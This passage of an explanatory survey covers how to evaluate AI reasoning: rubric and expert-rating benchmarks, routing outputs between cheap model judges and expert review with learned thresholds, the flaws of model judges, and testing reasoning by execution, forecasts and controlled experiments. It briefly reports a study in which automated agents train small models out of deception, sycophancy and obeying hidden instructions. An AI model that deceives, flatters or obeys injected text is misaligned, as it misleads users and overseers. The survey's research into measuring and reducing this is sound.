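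Length affects these scores a lot. A model that writes more has more chances to meet a criterion, and in several families a smaller, wordier model beat the largest one. A second version of the score therefore divides the result by the average length in thousands of characters. A model that scores 80 with 2,000 characters then gets 40, the same as a model that scores 40 with 1,000. That seems too harsh, since some dilemmas need a longer discussion.

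*MOREBENCH* and LMCA have complementary weaknesses. A list of criteria helps a judge notice what a response left out, as the lists of facts did for medical notes. But a response can mention every consideration on the list and still contain bad reasoning, as Opus 4's response about Aunt Dahlia did. An LMCA rating is more likely to catch bad reasoning in a critique, but a critique doesn't lose marks for missing a better objection.

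### One rater, telltale style and expert opinion

LMCA depends heavily on one rater, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have just one rating. For nearly all of those, the "average" expert rating is hers alone. In 2025 the researchers planned to have more critiques rated twice, and they have done so, but the average number of ratings per critique has fallen from 1.53 to 1.46.

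Her colleagues tend to agree with her. On 209 critiques that both had rated, Caspar Oesterheld's custom loss against her first ratings was 0.14, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5. But the raters work on the same project and have spent hours discussing how to rate, so they may share habits that other philosophers lack. Asking philosophers outside the group to rate a random sample, without discussion, would show how much of the agreement is specific to this group.

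A judge can also use style to predict a critique's rating. In the 2025 version, critiques by models were disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong, so a judge could score well by recognising who wrote each critique. Suppose models wrote half of the critiques and people the other half, with average ratings of 0.15 and 0.45, and that ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.25. A judge that gave every model-written critique 0.15 and every human-written one 0.45 would have a correlation of 0.51 with the experts, which is an LMCA score of 51, without assessing any arguments. These averages are invented, and the real effect may be much smaller. An evaluator can check for this problem by scoring the two halves separately, where this judge would do no better than chance. The experts don't see who wrote a critique when they rate it, but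 they can often guess, so style may influence their ratings too.

The most serious objection is that an answer can match expert opinion and still be wrong. Choosing cases on which experts agree doesn't remove the problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers compare research proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Baig et al. estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers on the resulting 92 pairs 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The selection makes the labels a more reliable record of expert opinion, but it excludes proposals that divide experts, and experts can share a mistaken view of what makes research promising.

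Expert agreement is still a useful measure while models are clearly worse than experts. For example, anyone who works through the argument about Aunt Dahlia can confirm that Opus 4 made a mistake. The measure becomes less useful as models improve. As with a faulty answer key, a model that copies the experts' mistakes will outscore one that disagrees with them only where they are wrong. In physics, *TheoPhysEval*'s experts could redo a calculation and find that the model had been right. On a conceptual question, experts reviewing a disagreement can only reassess the model's argument, and if they change their minds, the argument may be good or merely persuasive.

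## Deciding which outputs get the expensive check

Rating a short critique takes an expert about ten minutes, and refereeing a First Proof solution took about a day and a half. A lab with thousands of outputs can't give each one that much expert time, so it has to choose which ones the experts see.

A *cheap check* is a fast, fallible test that a lab can run on every output, such as a model judge's score. An *expensive check* is a slow one that the lab trusts, such as expert review. Suppose the cheap check scores each output from 0 (surely unsound) to 1 (surely sound). The lab can then accept or reject an output based on its score, or send it to the expensive check and follow that verdict.

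### Twenty reviews for a hundred outputs

Suppose a lab has 100 outputs and can afford 20 expert reviews. Its cheap check scores the outputs like this:

| Cheap score | Outputs | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 30 | 3 | 27 |

If nobody reviews an output, the lab accepts it when it scores at least 0.5 and rejects it otherwise. The next table assumes that the experts are always right and that one of the 20 lowest-scoring outputs is sound:

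| Outputs reviewed | Unsound accepted | Sound rejected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| 20 at random (average) | 7.2 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| The 20 with the lowest scores | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| The 20 in the middle (0.3 to 0.7) | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Reviewing the least confident outputs is worse than picking at random, because the lab would have rejected nearly all of them anyway. It becomes the best policy if the lab accepts everything by default, as a chatbot does when it shows users every answer. In that case, 42 unsound outputs would get through if nothing were reviewed. Reviewing the 20 least confident outputs would stop 19 of them, reviewing the middle band would stop 10, and a random audit would stop about 8.

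The right choice therefore depends on what happens to an output that nobody reviews. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues more generally that priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, how much harm it would do and how much the review costs. On the paper's benchmark, with a budget to review 20% of outputs, ranking by all four factors nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure. It did better on another, but only under assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

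### Why some reviews have to be random

After the middle-band reviews, the lab still accepts five unsound outputs, all with scores above 0.7. Processing more batches would not reveal these confident errors, because the experts never review high-scoring outputs. Their records would be the same whether the top band contained no errors or 25. To estimate how many there are, the lab needs a random audit, in which experts review outputs picked by chance from a known group.

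A single small audit can miss every error. If experts review ten of the 50 top-scoring outputs, they have a 31% chance of finding none of the five errors. If there were only one error, they would miss it 80% of the time. Bańka and Chudziak likewise find that partial checking is least informative when work is largely correct and contains a few hidden errors. But four random reviews per batch add up to 200 over 50 batches, enough to estimate a true error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points. Moving those four reviews from the middle band to the audit raises the average number of mistakes left in each batch from 8 to 9.2.

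A lab that audits some bands more heavily than others has to correct for this when it estimates overall accuracy. In the example, 90% of outputs in the top band are sound, compared with 50% in the middle band and 10% in the bottom. Pooling equal samples from each band would give an overall estimate of 50%, while weighting the bands by size gives the true figure of 58%. The weighted estimate is valid even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the lab uses them only to sort outputs into groups.

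Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they sampled equally from each group and 2.5 when they sampled in proportion to group size. A random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so sampling in proportion to size helped only a little.

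They also tried having a model judge mark everything and using the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. This could reduce the labels needed for only six of 56 model-judge pairings on the same test, and for none on a test that included images. Even a fairly good judge may not reduce them. By their formula, using the judge in the earlier table of 100 proofs, with *d* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, would require about 1.8 times as many labels as a plain random audit. Correcting the score also involves dividing by *d* − *f*, which magnifies small errors in the estimates of *d* and *f*.

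The same judge is still useful for sorting proofs. If experts audit random samples of the proofs it passed and the proofs it rejected, with each sample sized in proportion to its group, they need about a third fewer labels than if they sampled at random from all the proofs together.

### Learning the thresholds

A lab usually doesn't know in advance which scores it can trust. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, propose an algorithm called Selective Strong Verification that learns this as outputs arrive. The lab first sets two targets. α is the largest share of unsound outputs it is willing to accept without an expensive check, and β is the largest share of sound outputs it is willing to reject without one. If the expensive check is always right, α limits 1 − *d* for the whole procedure, and β limits *f*. The algorithm then handles each output as follows:

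1. The cheap check gives the output a score.
2. The algorithm accepts the output if the score is above an accept threshold and rejects it if the score is below a reject threshold. It sends anything in between to the expensive check.
3. With a small probability, it sends an output to the expensive check even though the score is outside the middle band, and follows the verdict.
4. After each expensive check, it adjusts the thresholds.

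Only unsound outputs change the accept threshold. If an unsound output scored above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/*q*; otherwise, it falls by ηα/*q*. Here η is a step size, and *q* is the probability that the algorithm sent that output to the expensive check.

Suppose the accept threshold is 0.80, α is 0.15, η is 0.01, and the algorithm randomly checks 10% of confident outputs (*q* = 0.1). If a check finds that an output with a score of 0.9 is unsound, the threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.85 / 0.1, or 0.085, to 0.885. Dividing by *q* accounts for the roughly nine similar outputs that go unchecked for each one checked. An unsound output in the middle band, where *q* is 1, lowers the threshold by only 0.0015. The rises and falls balance when the target of 15% of unsound outputs score above the threshold.

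The reject threshold drops sharply when a random check finds a sound output that the algorithm would have rejected, and rises slightly after other sound outputs. Without the random checks, the accept threshold could settle far too low and nothing would correct it.

### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with 95% probability, the share of unsound outputs that the algorithm wrongly accepts is at most α plus a margin. (The lab can choose a probability other than 95%.) The result holds for any model, any cheap check and any sequence of questions, even if the questions get harder over time. With *N* unsound outputs and a minimum checking probability of *q*, the margin is about

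(1 + 2η/*q*) / (η*N*) + √(8.8 / (*Nq*)) + 1.5 / (*Nq*).

With the settings above, the margin is 0.43 after 1,000 unsound outputs, so the algorithm is guaranteed only to wrongly accept no more than 58% of them. After 100,000, the margin is 0.03. Few labs will ever have experts review work on that scale, so the guarantee alone is weak reassurance. In experiments with both targets at 0.05, the algorithm did much better than its guarantee, with final error rates between 0.043 and 0.054.

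The guarantee also holds only on average over all outputs. Because the thresholds depend only on the score, an overall error rate of 15% could mean 5% on algebra and 25% on geometry. And α limits the share of unsound outputs that the lab accepts, but on hard questions a large share of the accepted outputs can still be unsound.

### Calibration and sharpness

A cheap check is calibrated if its scores match the true probabilities, so that 80% of the outputs scoring 0.8 are sound. With a calibrated check, a lab can calculate its thresholds directly. Suppose an expert check costs $400, accepting an unsound output costs $4,000 and rejecting a sound one costs $1,000. At a score of *p*, accepting costs $4,000 × (1 − *p*) on average and rejecting costs $1,000 × *p*, so the expert check is cheapest when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.9. Kiyani and colleagues prove that some rule with two thresholds is always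 optimal for a calibrated check. If the check were miscalibrated and only 70% of outputs scoring 0.95 were sound, each acceptance at that score would cost $1,200 on average instead of the expected $200.

Besides being calibrated, the check has to be *sharp*, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. A check that gave all 100 outputs in the earlier example a score of 0.58 would be perfectly calibrated, but at these prices every output would go to the expert.

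In the mathematics experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved competition problems and DeepSeek-Chat scored the solutions:

| Problem difficulty | Solutions correct | Average score if correct | Average score if incorrect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 92% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Level 3 | 83% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Level 5 | 48% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The scores were least informative on the hardest problems, where the lab most needs them. At level 5, checking every solution gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 expensive checks per problem, while the algorithm reached 60% with 2 checks per problem.

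In the other experiment, the model filled in small 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and the algorithm decided which moves to check:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm, α = β = 0.01 | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Algorithm, α = β = 0.05 | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Algorithm, α = β = 0.10 | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Algorithm, α = β = 0.30 | 34.5% | 0.68 |
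| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

Raising the average number of expensive checks per puzzle from zero to 2.06 solves one more puzzle for every 24 checks. Raising it from 2.06 to 5.32 solves one more for about every 155 additional checks.

Both experiments used automated checks instead of human experts. A program compared each Sudoku move with the known solution, and GPT-4o compared each final mathematics answer with an answer key. The results therefore show how many expensive checks the algorithm would need if those checks were reliable and consistent. The mathematics check would have passed any solution that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning.

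### Choosing among several cheap checks

A cheap check that works on easy questions may fail on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, October 2026) extends the algorithm to a pool of cheap checkers with different prices. For each output, the extended version picks one checker at random, favouring those with the best combined record on accuracy and cost. It then combines that checker's score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with the output. Each checker has its own pair of thresholds, which the algorithm adjusts much as before.

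They tested it with two small models as checkers, at assumed costs of 0.1 and 0.2, where an expensive check costs 1. Both error targets were 0.2. These are the results on competition mathematics:

| Method | Problems solved | Unsound accepted | Sound rejected | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper checker only | 67.8% | 77% | 8% | 0.37 |
| Dearer checker only | 69.8% | 58% | 8% | 0.34 |
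| Choosing between them | 73.3% | 16% | 19% | 0.31 |

The single-checker algorithm also missed its target for unsound outputs on the other three sets of questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the guarantee, which allows a wide margin when there are only a few hundred problems with up to five answers each. The checkers were also poor, giving even wrong mathematics answers an average score of about 0.83. Agreement among the answers adds information that those scores lack, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using agreement from the effect of choosing between checkers.

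The cost saving is doubtful. A cost of 0.31 implies that the algorithm used the cheaper checker about 87% of the time, but elsewhere the paper reports 55% on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. At those rates the cost would be between 0.34 and 0.38, about the same as with one checker. The figures may come from different runs.

### How good model judges are

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at producing them, in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were also better at accepting correct work than at rejecting incorrect work. Giving them explicit criteria helped.

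Models seem more likely to miss flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning but kept the answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a premise from the question, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they recognised between 25% (OpenAI's o1) and 83% (Claude Fable 5) of the spoiled solutions as flawed. When the answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97%. On a set of easier problems, 195 people solved 81% and recognised 75% of the spoiled solutions.

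The models often solved the problem themselves and approved the solution after getting the same answer. For each of four open models, Sun and colleagues took solutions that the model had wrongly approved and changed only the final answer, for example from 20 to 21. This reversed between 50% and 87% of the verdicts.

Some of the flaws are debatable, since a teacher may not mind a skipped step, and people did little better than chance on solutions with a step missing. But a judge with this habit adds little to an answer key, because it tends to miss the same errors the key does.

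Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) found that open models rejected 76–85% of valid solutions to linear equations when the working took an unusual form.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the problem and on who wrote the solution. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems. On harder problems, the judges rejected more correct solutions, partly because they tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions they caught, but the strength of the model that wrote the solutions mattered. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of wrong mathematics solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones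 made a mistake early and reasoned consistently from it.

These models are old, but the same problem could affect any lab that upgrades the model writing its outputs and keeps the same judge. Thresholds that suited the old model's errors may be too lenient for the new one's, and better explanations may not make up for this. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models on five benchmarks and found that scaling and further training made models much more accurate, but their justifications made it no easier for raters to tell right answers from wrong ones.

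A lab can improve its cheap check by choosing the judge carefully. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the earlier table of 100 proofs, 40% of all proofs were right, compared with 67% of the proofs the judge accepted, a gain of 27 points. Across the 37 models in the study, gains were smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked work from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

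Different judges also make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models shared on average only 16% of their errors on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A lab could therefore send outputs to an expert when its judges disagree, but it would still need random audits to find the errors that all the judges miss.

A judge that can rewrite answers may do more harm than good, so counting only its corrections can mislead. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 of another model's wrong answers but made 122 right ones wrong, so the number of right answers fell from 786 to 762. GPT-5.4-mini was the better judge even though it corrected fewer answers (93), because it made only 66 right answers wrong and raised the total to 813.

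### Finding the actual error

A judge can reject an unsound solution for the wrong reason, which gives no help to someone trying to fix it and may not work on the next solution. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide five datasets for testing this, covering medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Each contains long solutions or arguments, with expert-checked information about what is wrong in most of the flawed ones. A judge has to say whether the work is flawed, and then identify the flaw. Individual human experts scored as follows on four of the tests:

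| Material | Correct verdict | Flaw identified |
|---|---|---|
| Hard medical questions | 58% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
| Law | 90% | 59% |
| Lojban grammar | 92% | 87% |

Some of the gap between the columns comes from experts describing the same flaw differently, or noticing a different one. A model decided whether two descriptions matched, which may have added mistakes. But models that are similarly good at giving a verdict can still differ in how well they find the error. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models of early 2025 at the first task and much worse at the second.

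The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program by faulty reasoning. Human experts identified the recorded flaw in only 26% of them.

In 2025, models matched or beat the human experts on most of the FindTheFlaws datasets, with Lojban as the clear exception, so the benchmark probably can't rank today's best judges. It can still test whether a method, such as showing a judge another model's critique, helps a weak judge find real errors.

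### When the expensive check is wrong

Clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, but on 97 of the 319 questions neither of the two clinicians gave the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key were wrong, or whether British and American practice differed, so they left these questions out of their results. On the rest, a clinician acting as judge, whom a lab might well have used as its expensive check, caught only 44% of the flawed solutions.

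The guarantee of Selective Strong Verification covers only agreement with the expensive check. Suppose an expert misses 20% of unsound outputs and α is 0.05. Of 100 unsound outputs, the expert would reject 80, and the algorithm may accept four of those as well as all 20 that the expert would miss. Up to 24% of unsound outputs then get through, while the lab believes the figure is about 5%. Random audits don't help if the same expert carries them out.

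*Grading the Graders* (2026) therefore treats the source of truth behind a verdict as a separate property of any verification method. The Sudoku results relied on a known solution, and First Proof's grades relied on referees who almost always agreed on which proofs passed. On a conceptual question, a lab could use a panel of philosophers' considered rating as the expensive check and a model's rating to decide which arguments the panel should see. The guarantee would limit how often the lab's decisions differed from the panel's, but the panel could still be wrong.

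## Judging reasoning by the results of using it

Downstream evaluation scores reasoning by the results of using it. This makes it less reliant on the opinions of experts, who can all make the same mistake when they judge an argument by reading it. If a model proposes a new way to train language models, for example, a lab can train one that way and measure what happens. A reviewer who is asked whether the proposal looks useful is only predicting the result, so the review is not downstream evaluation, even if its rubric has an entry for usefulness.

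Such predictions can be poor. *HindSight* (2026) had a model judge rate 200 AI-generated research ideas, then checked which ones matched papers published later. The more novel the judge rated an idea, the less likely it was to match a later paper (a correlation of −0.29). The ratings may still be partly accurate, since few other people are about to publish a truly novel idea. But they would have misled anyone who used them to predict what researchers would publish.

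Model judges are also a weak substitute for expert ones. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) collected 25,139 expert ratings of hypotheses, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with them on any dimension. The models rated almost everything as acceptable. But expert ratings of untested ideas are predictions too. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), blind reviewers rated AI proposals 20 points below published papers on expected success and only 4 points below on presentation. The reviews alone can't show whether the proposals would have failed, and the reviewers' suspicion that AI had written 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers may have influenced their scores.

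An evaluator can judge reasoning by its results in at least four ways. They can carry out a proposed idea, wait for the outcome of a forecast, give the reasoning to someone with a task and compare their results with a control group's, or measure whether the reasoning makes later text more predictable.

### Carrying out the idea

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) had written the other 24. Each researcher chose topics they knew and received a random idea on one of them, without being told its source. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

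In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the same ideas from the proposals alone, so each idea has a score from before and after execution. These are the averages out of 10:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more after execution than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas also scored higher after execution, but with only 43 ideas, chance could explain the differences. Most of them become significant if you count each of the 181 reviews separately, but four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about whether people or AI have better ideas. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but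 weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the experiments would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if its experiments worked, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so reviewers could tell little from the proposals about which projects would turn out well.

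The final scores were still opinions, though better informed ones. Si and colleagues also left out one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the details of the method. This kept the researcher's additions from affecting the comparison, but an evaluator who wants to know how often ideas work should count an idea too vague to carry out as a failure.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models and human researchers, but follow-up work has automated the execution. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models wrote ideas for improving the training of language models, then coded and ran them. The best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised accuracy on one task from 48.0% to 60.4%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that an automated system of this kind could run over 90% of the ideas that two Claude 4.5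 models proposed for pretraining. This makes execution much easier where a program can measure success. However, when the researchers trained a model on the results of its ideas, the model settled on simple ones.

### Waiting for a forecast to resolve

If reasoning leads to a forecast, an evaluator can wait and see what happens. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI programs, or bots, with ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. In spring 2026, the Pros answered 99 questions, such as what petrol would cost in April, that Metaculus had picked at random from those the bots answered. The Pros had three days per question and the bots an hour and a half, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined each side's answers into a team forecast. It chose the ten bots for the team by their results on other questions, so that no bot could make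 the team through luck on the 99.

If the event happens, the bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 75% and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.75), or about −22. If it doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no", and the bots score 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.25), or about +47. A worse forecast can therefore score much higher on a single question, so only the average over many questions is very informative.

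Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average for each round:

| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots' score of −0.26 is equivalent to giving 49.9% to events that the Pros gave 50%. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than nine times in ten. Four individual Pros still beat every bot. Adding more bots did not improve the team, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

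A tie on so few questions doesn't rule out a real difference. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37, which implies that scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions to measure the average to within one point. The test can show that bots have caught up a great deal since 2025, but it can't rank two nearly equal forecasters.

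Forecast scores also depend only on the probability, so a bot isn't penalized if it reached a good number through bad reasoning, or none. On ForecastBench, another test, some questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and a bot can simply copy that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, raises the same problem, noting that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws the more favourable conclusion in its title (superforecasters are people with exceptional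 forecasting records). To test reasoning with forecasts, an evaluator should count only the improvement over a price or consensus that anyone could copy.

Many arguments don't lead to a forecast that will resolve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters match or beat top humans on traditional questions, but says researchers still have to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions. One example is how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. If the party has a 20% chance of winning, four in five such questions will never resolve, so an evaluator needs five times as many. It is even harder to check whether the election *caused* a crash, because nobody sees what would have happened if the other party had won.

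### Giving the reasoning to someone with a task

If an argument is useful, people or models that have read it should do better at some task than a control group that hasn't. Error verifiability uses a similar comparison, where the task is to spot wrong answers, but the task could also be designing an experiment or fixing a program.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran something close to this test in a study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Their automated researchers, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, each tried to train a small open model out of one unwanted behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy or obeying instructions hidden in a document. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of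 the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance that the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to write 30 ideas for the same problems. They gave the agents in 30 runs one idea per run, and let the agents in another 30 runs choose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to try it faithfully first, and could then change or abandon it. Starting with a human idea made no measurable difference to the final scores.

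The ideas may still have been good. Both sets of agents had read a survey of existing methods, and the best human idea for reducing deception used the same mechanism as the best method the agents found for themselves. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. A comparison with a control measures what reasoning adds to what its users already know or can work out, so a correct argument can score zero if they don't need it.

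A smaller comparison in the same study shows why one run per group isn't enough. Agents without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap on sycophancy when they had a literature survey and 20.7% when they didn't. When Chen and colleagues repeated a run under the same conditions, the scores varied by more than that difference, so the result isn't clear evidence that reading the survey helped.

### Whether reasoning makes later text predictable

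A physicist who understands a derivation can often guess the next line. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) turns this into an automatic test. A program cuts off an equation in a recent paper partway through. The model being tested reads the preceding 10,000 characters and the start of the equation, then writes a forecast of the rest. A second model, the scorer, estimates how probable the true ending is with and without the forecast.

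Let *X* be the text the scorer sees, *Z* the forecast and *Y* the true ending, which has *T* tokens (words or fragments of symbols). The likelihood lift is

[log *p*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − log *p*(*Y* | *X*)] / *T*.

A positive lift means the forecast made the true ending more probable. Measuring lift doesn't require a person or a model to judge whether the forecast is correct.

One badly surprising token can outweigh several good predictions, so Ranard counts any token with a log probability below −2 (a probability below about 13.5%) as exactly −2. In this invented example, a forecast gets three tokens right and then uses a different symbol from the paper:

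| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average log | Average with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the forecast | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.38 | −1.30 |
| Probability with the forecast | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.001 | −2.08 | −0.86 |

The forecast was mostly right, but without the limit its lift would be −0.70. The limit raises it to about +0.45.

A model could get a positive lift without predicting anything, by copying useful text from earlier in the paper. To control for this, Ranard replaces the forecast with an equal amount of recent text from the paper. On 1,363 equations from 138 papers in physics and mathematical physics, forecasts from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the small GPT-5.4 nano beat this control with both of Ranard's scorers. More reasoning effort generally helped, but the difference between GPT-5.5's medium and high settings was small.

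A forecast might also help merely by adapting the scorer to the style of physics papers. As a tougher control, Ranard trained the scorer further on text without forecasts and tested it on papers not used in training. GPT-5.5's forecasts still beat this control, but GPT-5.4 nano's did not, so the small model's earlier success may have had little to do with working out the equation.

The method can rank models by average results but can't show whether a particular forecast is good, since many equations have several equivalent forms. It also rewards predicting what the author wrote, including any mistakes. Forecasts still helped on longer passages, but the results were noisier and most of the benefit came near the start. If someone applied the method to philosophy, a model could score well by learning how a particular philosopher tends to argue.

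### A worked test for a speculative argument

Suppose a model offers this invented argument:

*A writer who can prove a step usually has something to write about it, and one who can't has to pass over it quickly. Errors in AI-written proofs should therefore cluster in important steps with short justifications. Referees should read those steps first.*

First Proof's referees complained about hasty treatment of the hardest step, but the advice is still speculative, since a short justification may just mean that the step is easy.

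Graduate students in mathematics get 20 minutes per proof to identify the first unsound step or report that there is none. Half of the proofs contain one error that experts have already located, and the rest are sound. The experimenters use proofs written after the argument, so the argument can't have been fitted to them.

Before starting, a randomly chosen half of the students read the argument. The other half read an equally long and confident text that advises checking the longest calculations first. A control group that read nothing would be less informative, because almost any advice might make people more careful.

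The experimenters measure the share of errors that students locate and the share of sound proofs in which they report an error. They decide in advance that a gain of 10 percentage points in the share of errors located would make the argument worth using. If the control group finds 40% of the errors, the experimenters need about 384 attempts at unsound proofs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. They need more if each student contributes several attempts, because attempts by the same student aren't independent.

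These are some possible results, with a 95% interval for the difference in errors found:

| Errors found, argument and control | Interval for the difference | False alarms, argument and control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% and 40% | +5 to +19 points | 15% and 15% | The argument helps |
| 52% and 40% | +5 to +19 points | 35% and 15% | Students may only have become more suspicious |
| 41% and 40% | −6 to +8 points | 15% and 15% | Counts against the argument, as it rules out a gain of 10 points |
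| 44% and 40% (100 attempts each) | −10 to +18 points | 15% and 15% | Too few attempts to tell |

The experimenters have to state which result would count as a failure before they see the data. Otherwise, someone who likes the argument can always explain away a failure by saying that the students were inexperienced or the proofs unusual.

For a conceptual question, such as whether utilitarianism is right, a test could at most show that an argument helps people with a related task, such as anticipating objections.

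### What a good result shows

False reasoning can still lead to good results. Many nineteenth-century reformers believed that foul smells caused cholera, and they built sewers to remove the smells. The sewers reduced cholera by keeping sewage out of drinking water. A test of the reformers' advice would have shown that it worked, but a city that acted on the same theory by perfuming its streets would not have reduced cholera. In the worked test, students might likewise do better because the argument led them to skip routine steps, even if its claim about where errors cluster is false.

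Evaluators can check the explanation separately. The experimenters could count where the errors in the proofs are. Chen and colleagues restricted what their agents could use and compared the results for sycophancy. With one standard training technique and any data they chose, the agents closed at most 4.5% of the gap. They closed 18.7% when they could also train the model to stay close to the outputs of a chosen teacher, usually a version of itself, and 26.4% with no restrictions. An explanation that attributed the gain to the training data would have been mostly wrong, but the proposal would have scored just as high. Each figure comes from a single run, so the figures are only a rough guide.

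Sound reasoning can also fail because someone carries it out badly. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that the results of executing an idea depend on both the quality of the idea and the skill with which it is implemented. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, three of the four AI research ideas chosen for a full automated project failed during implementation. Such failures may reflect the idea, the program that carried it out, or both. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) tries to separate the two in economics and attributes 29% of the quality gap between AI and human papers to execution and the rest to the ideas.

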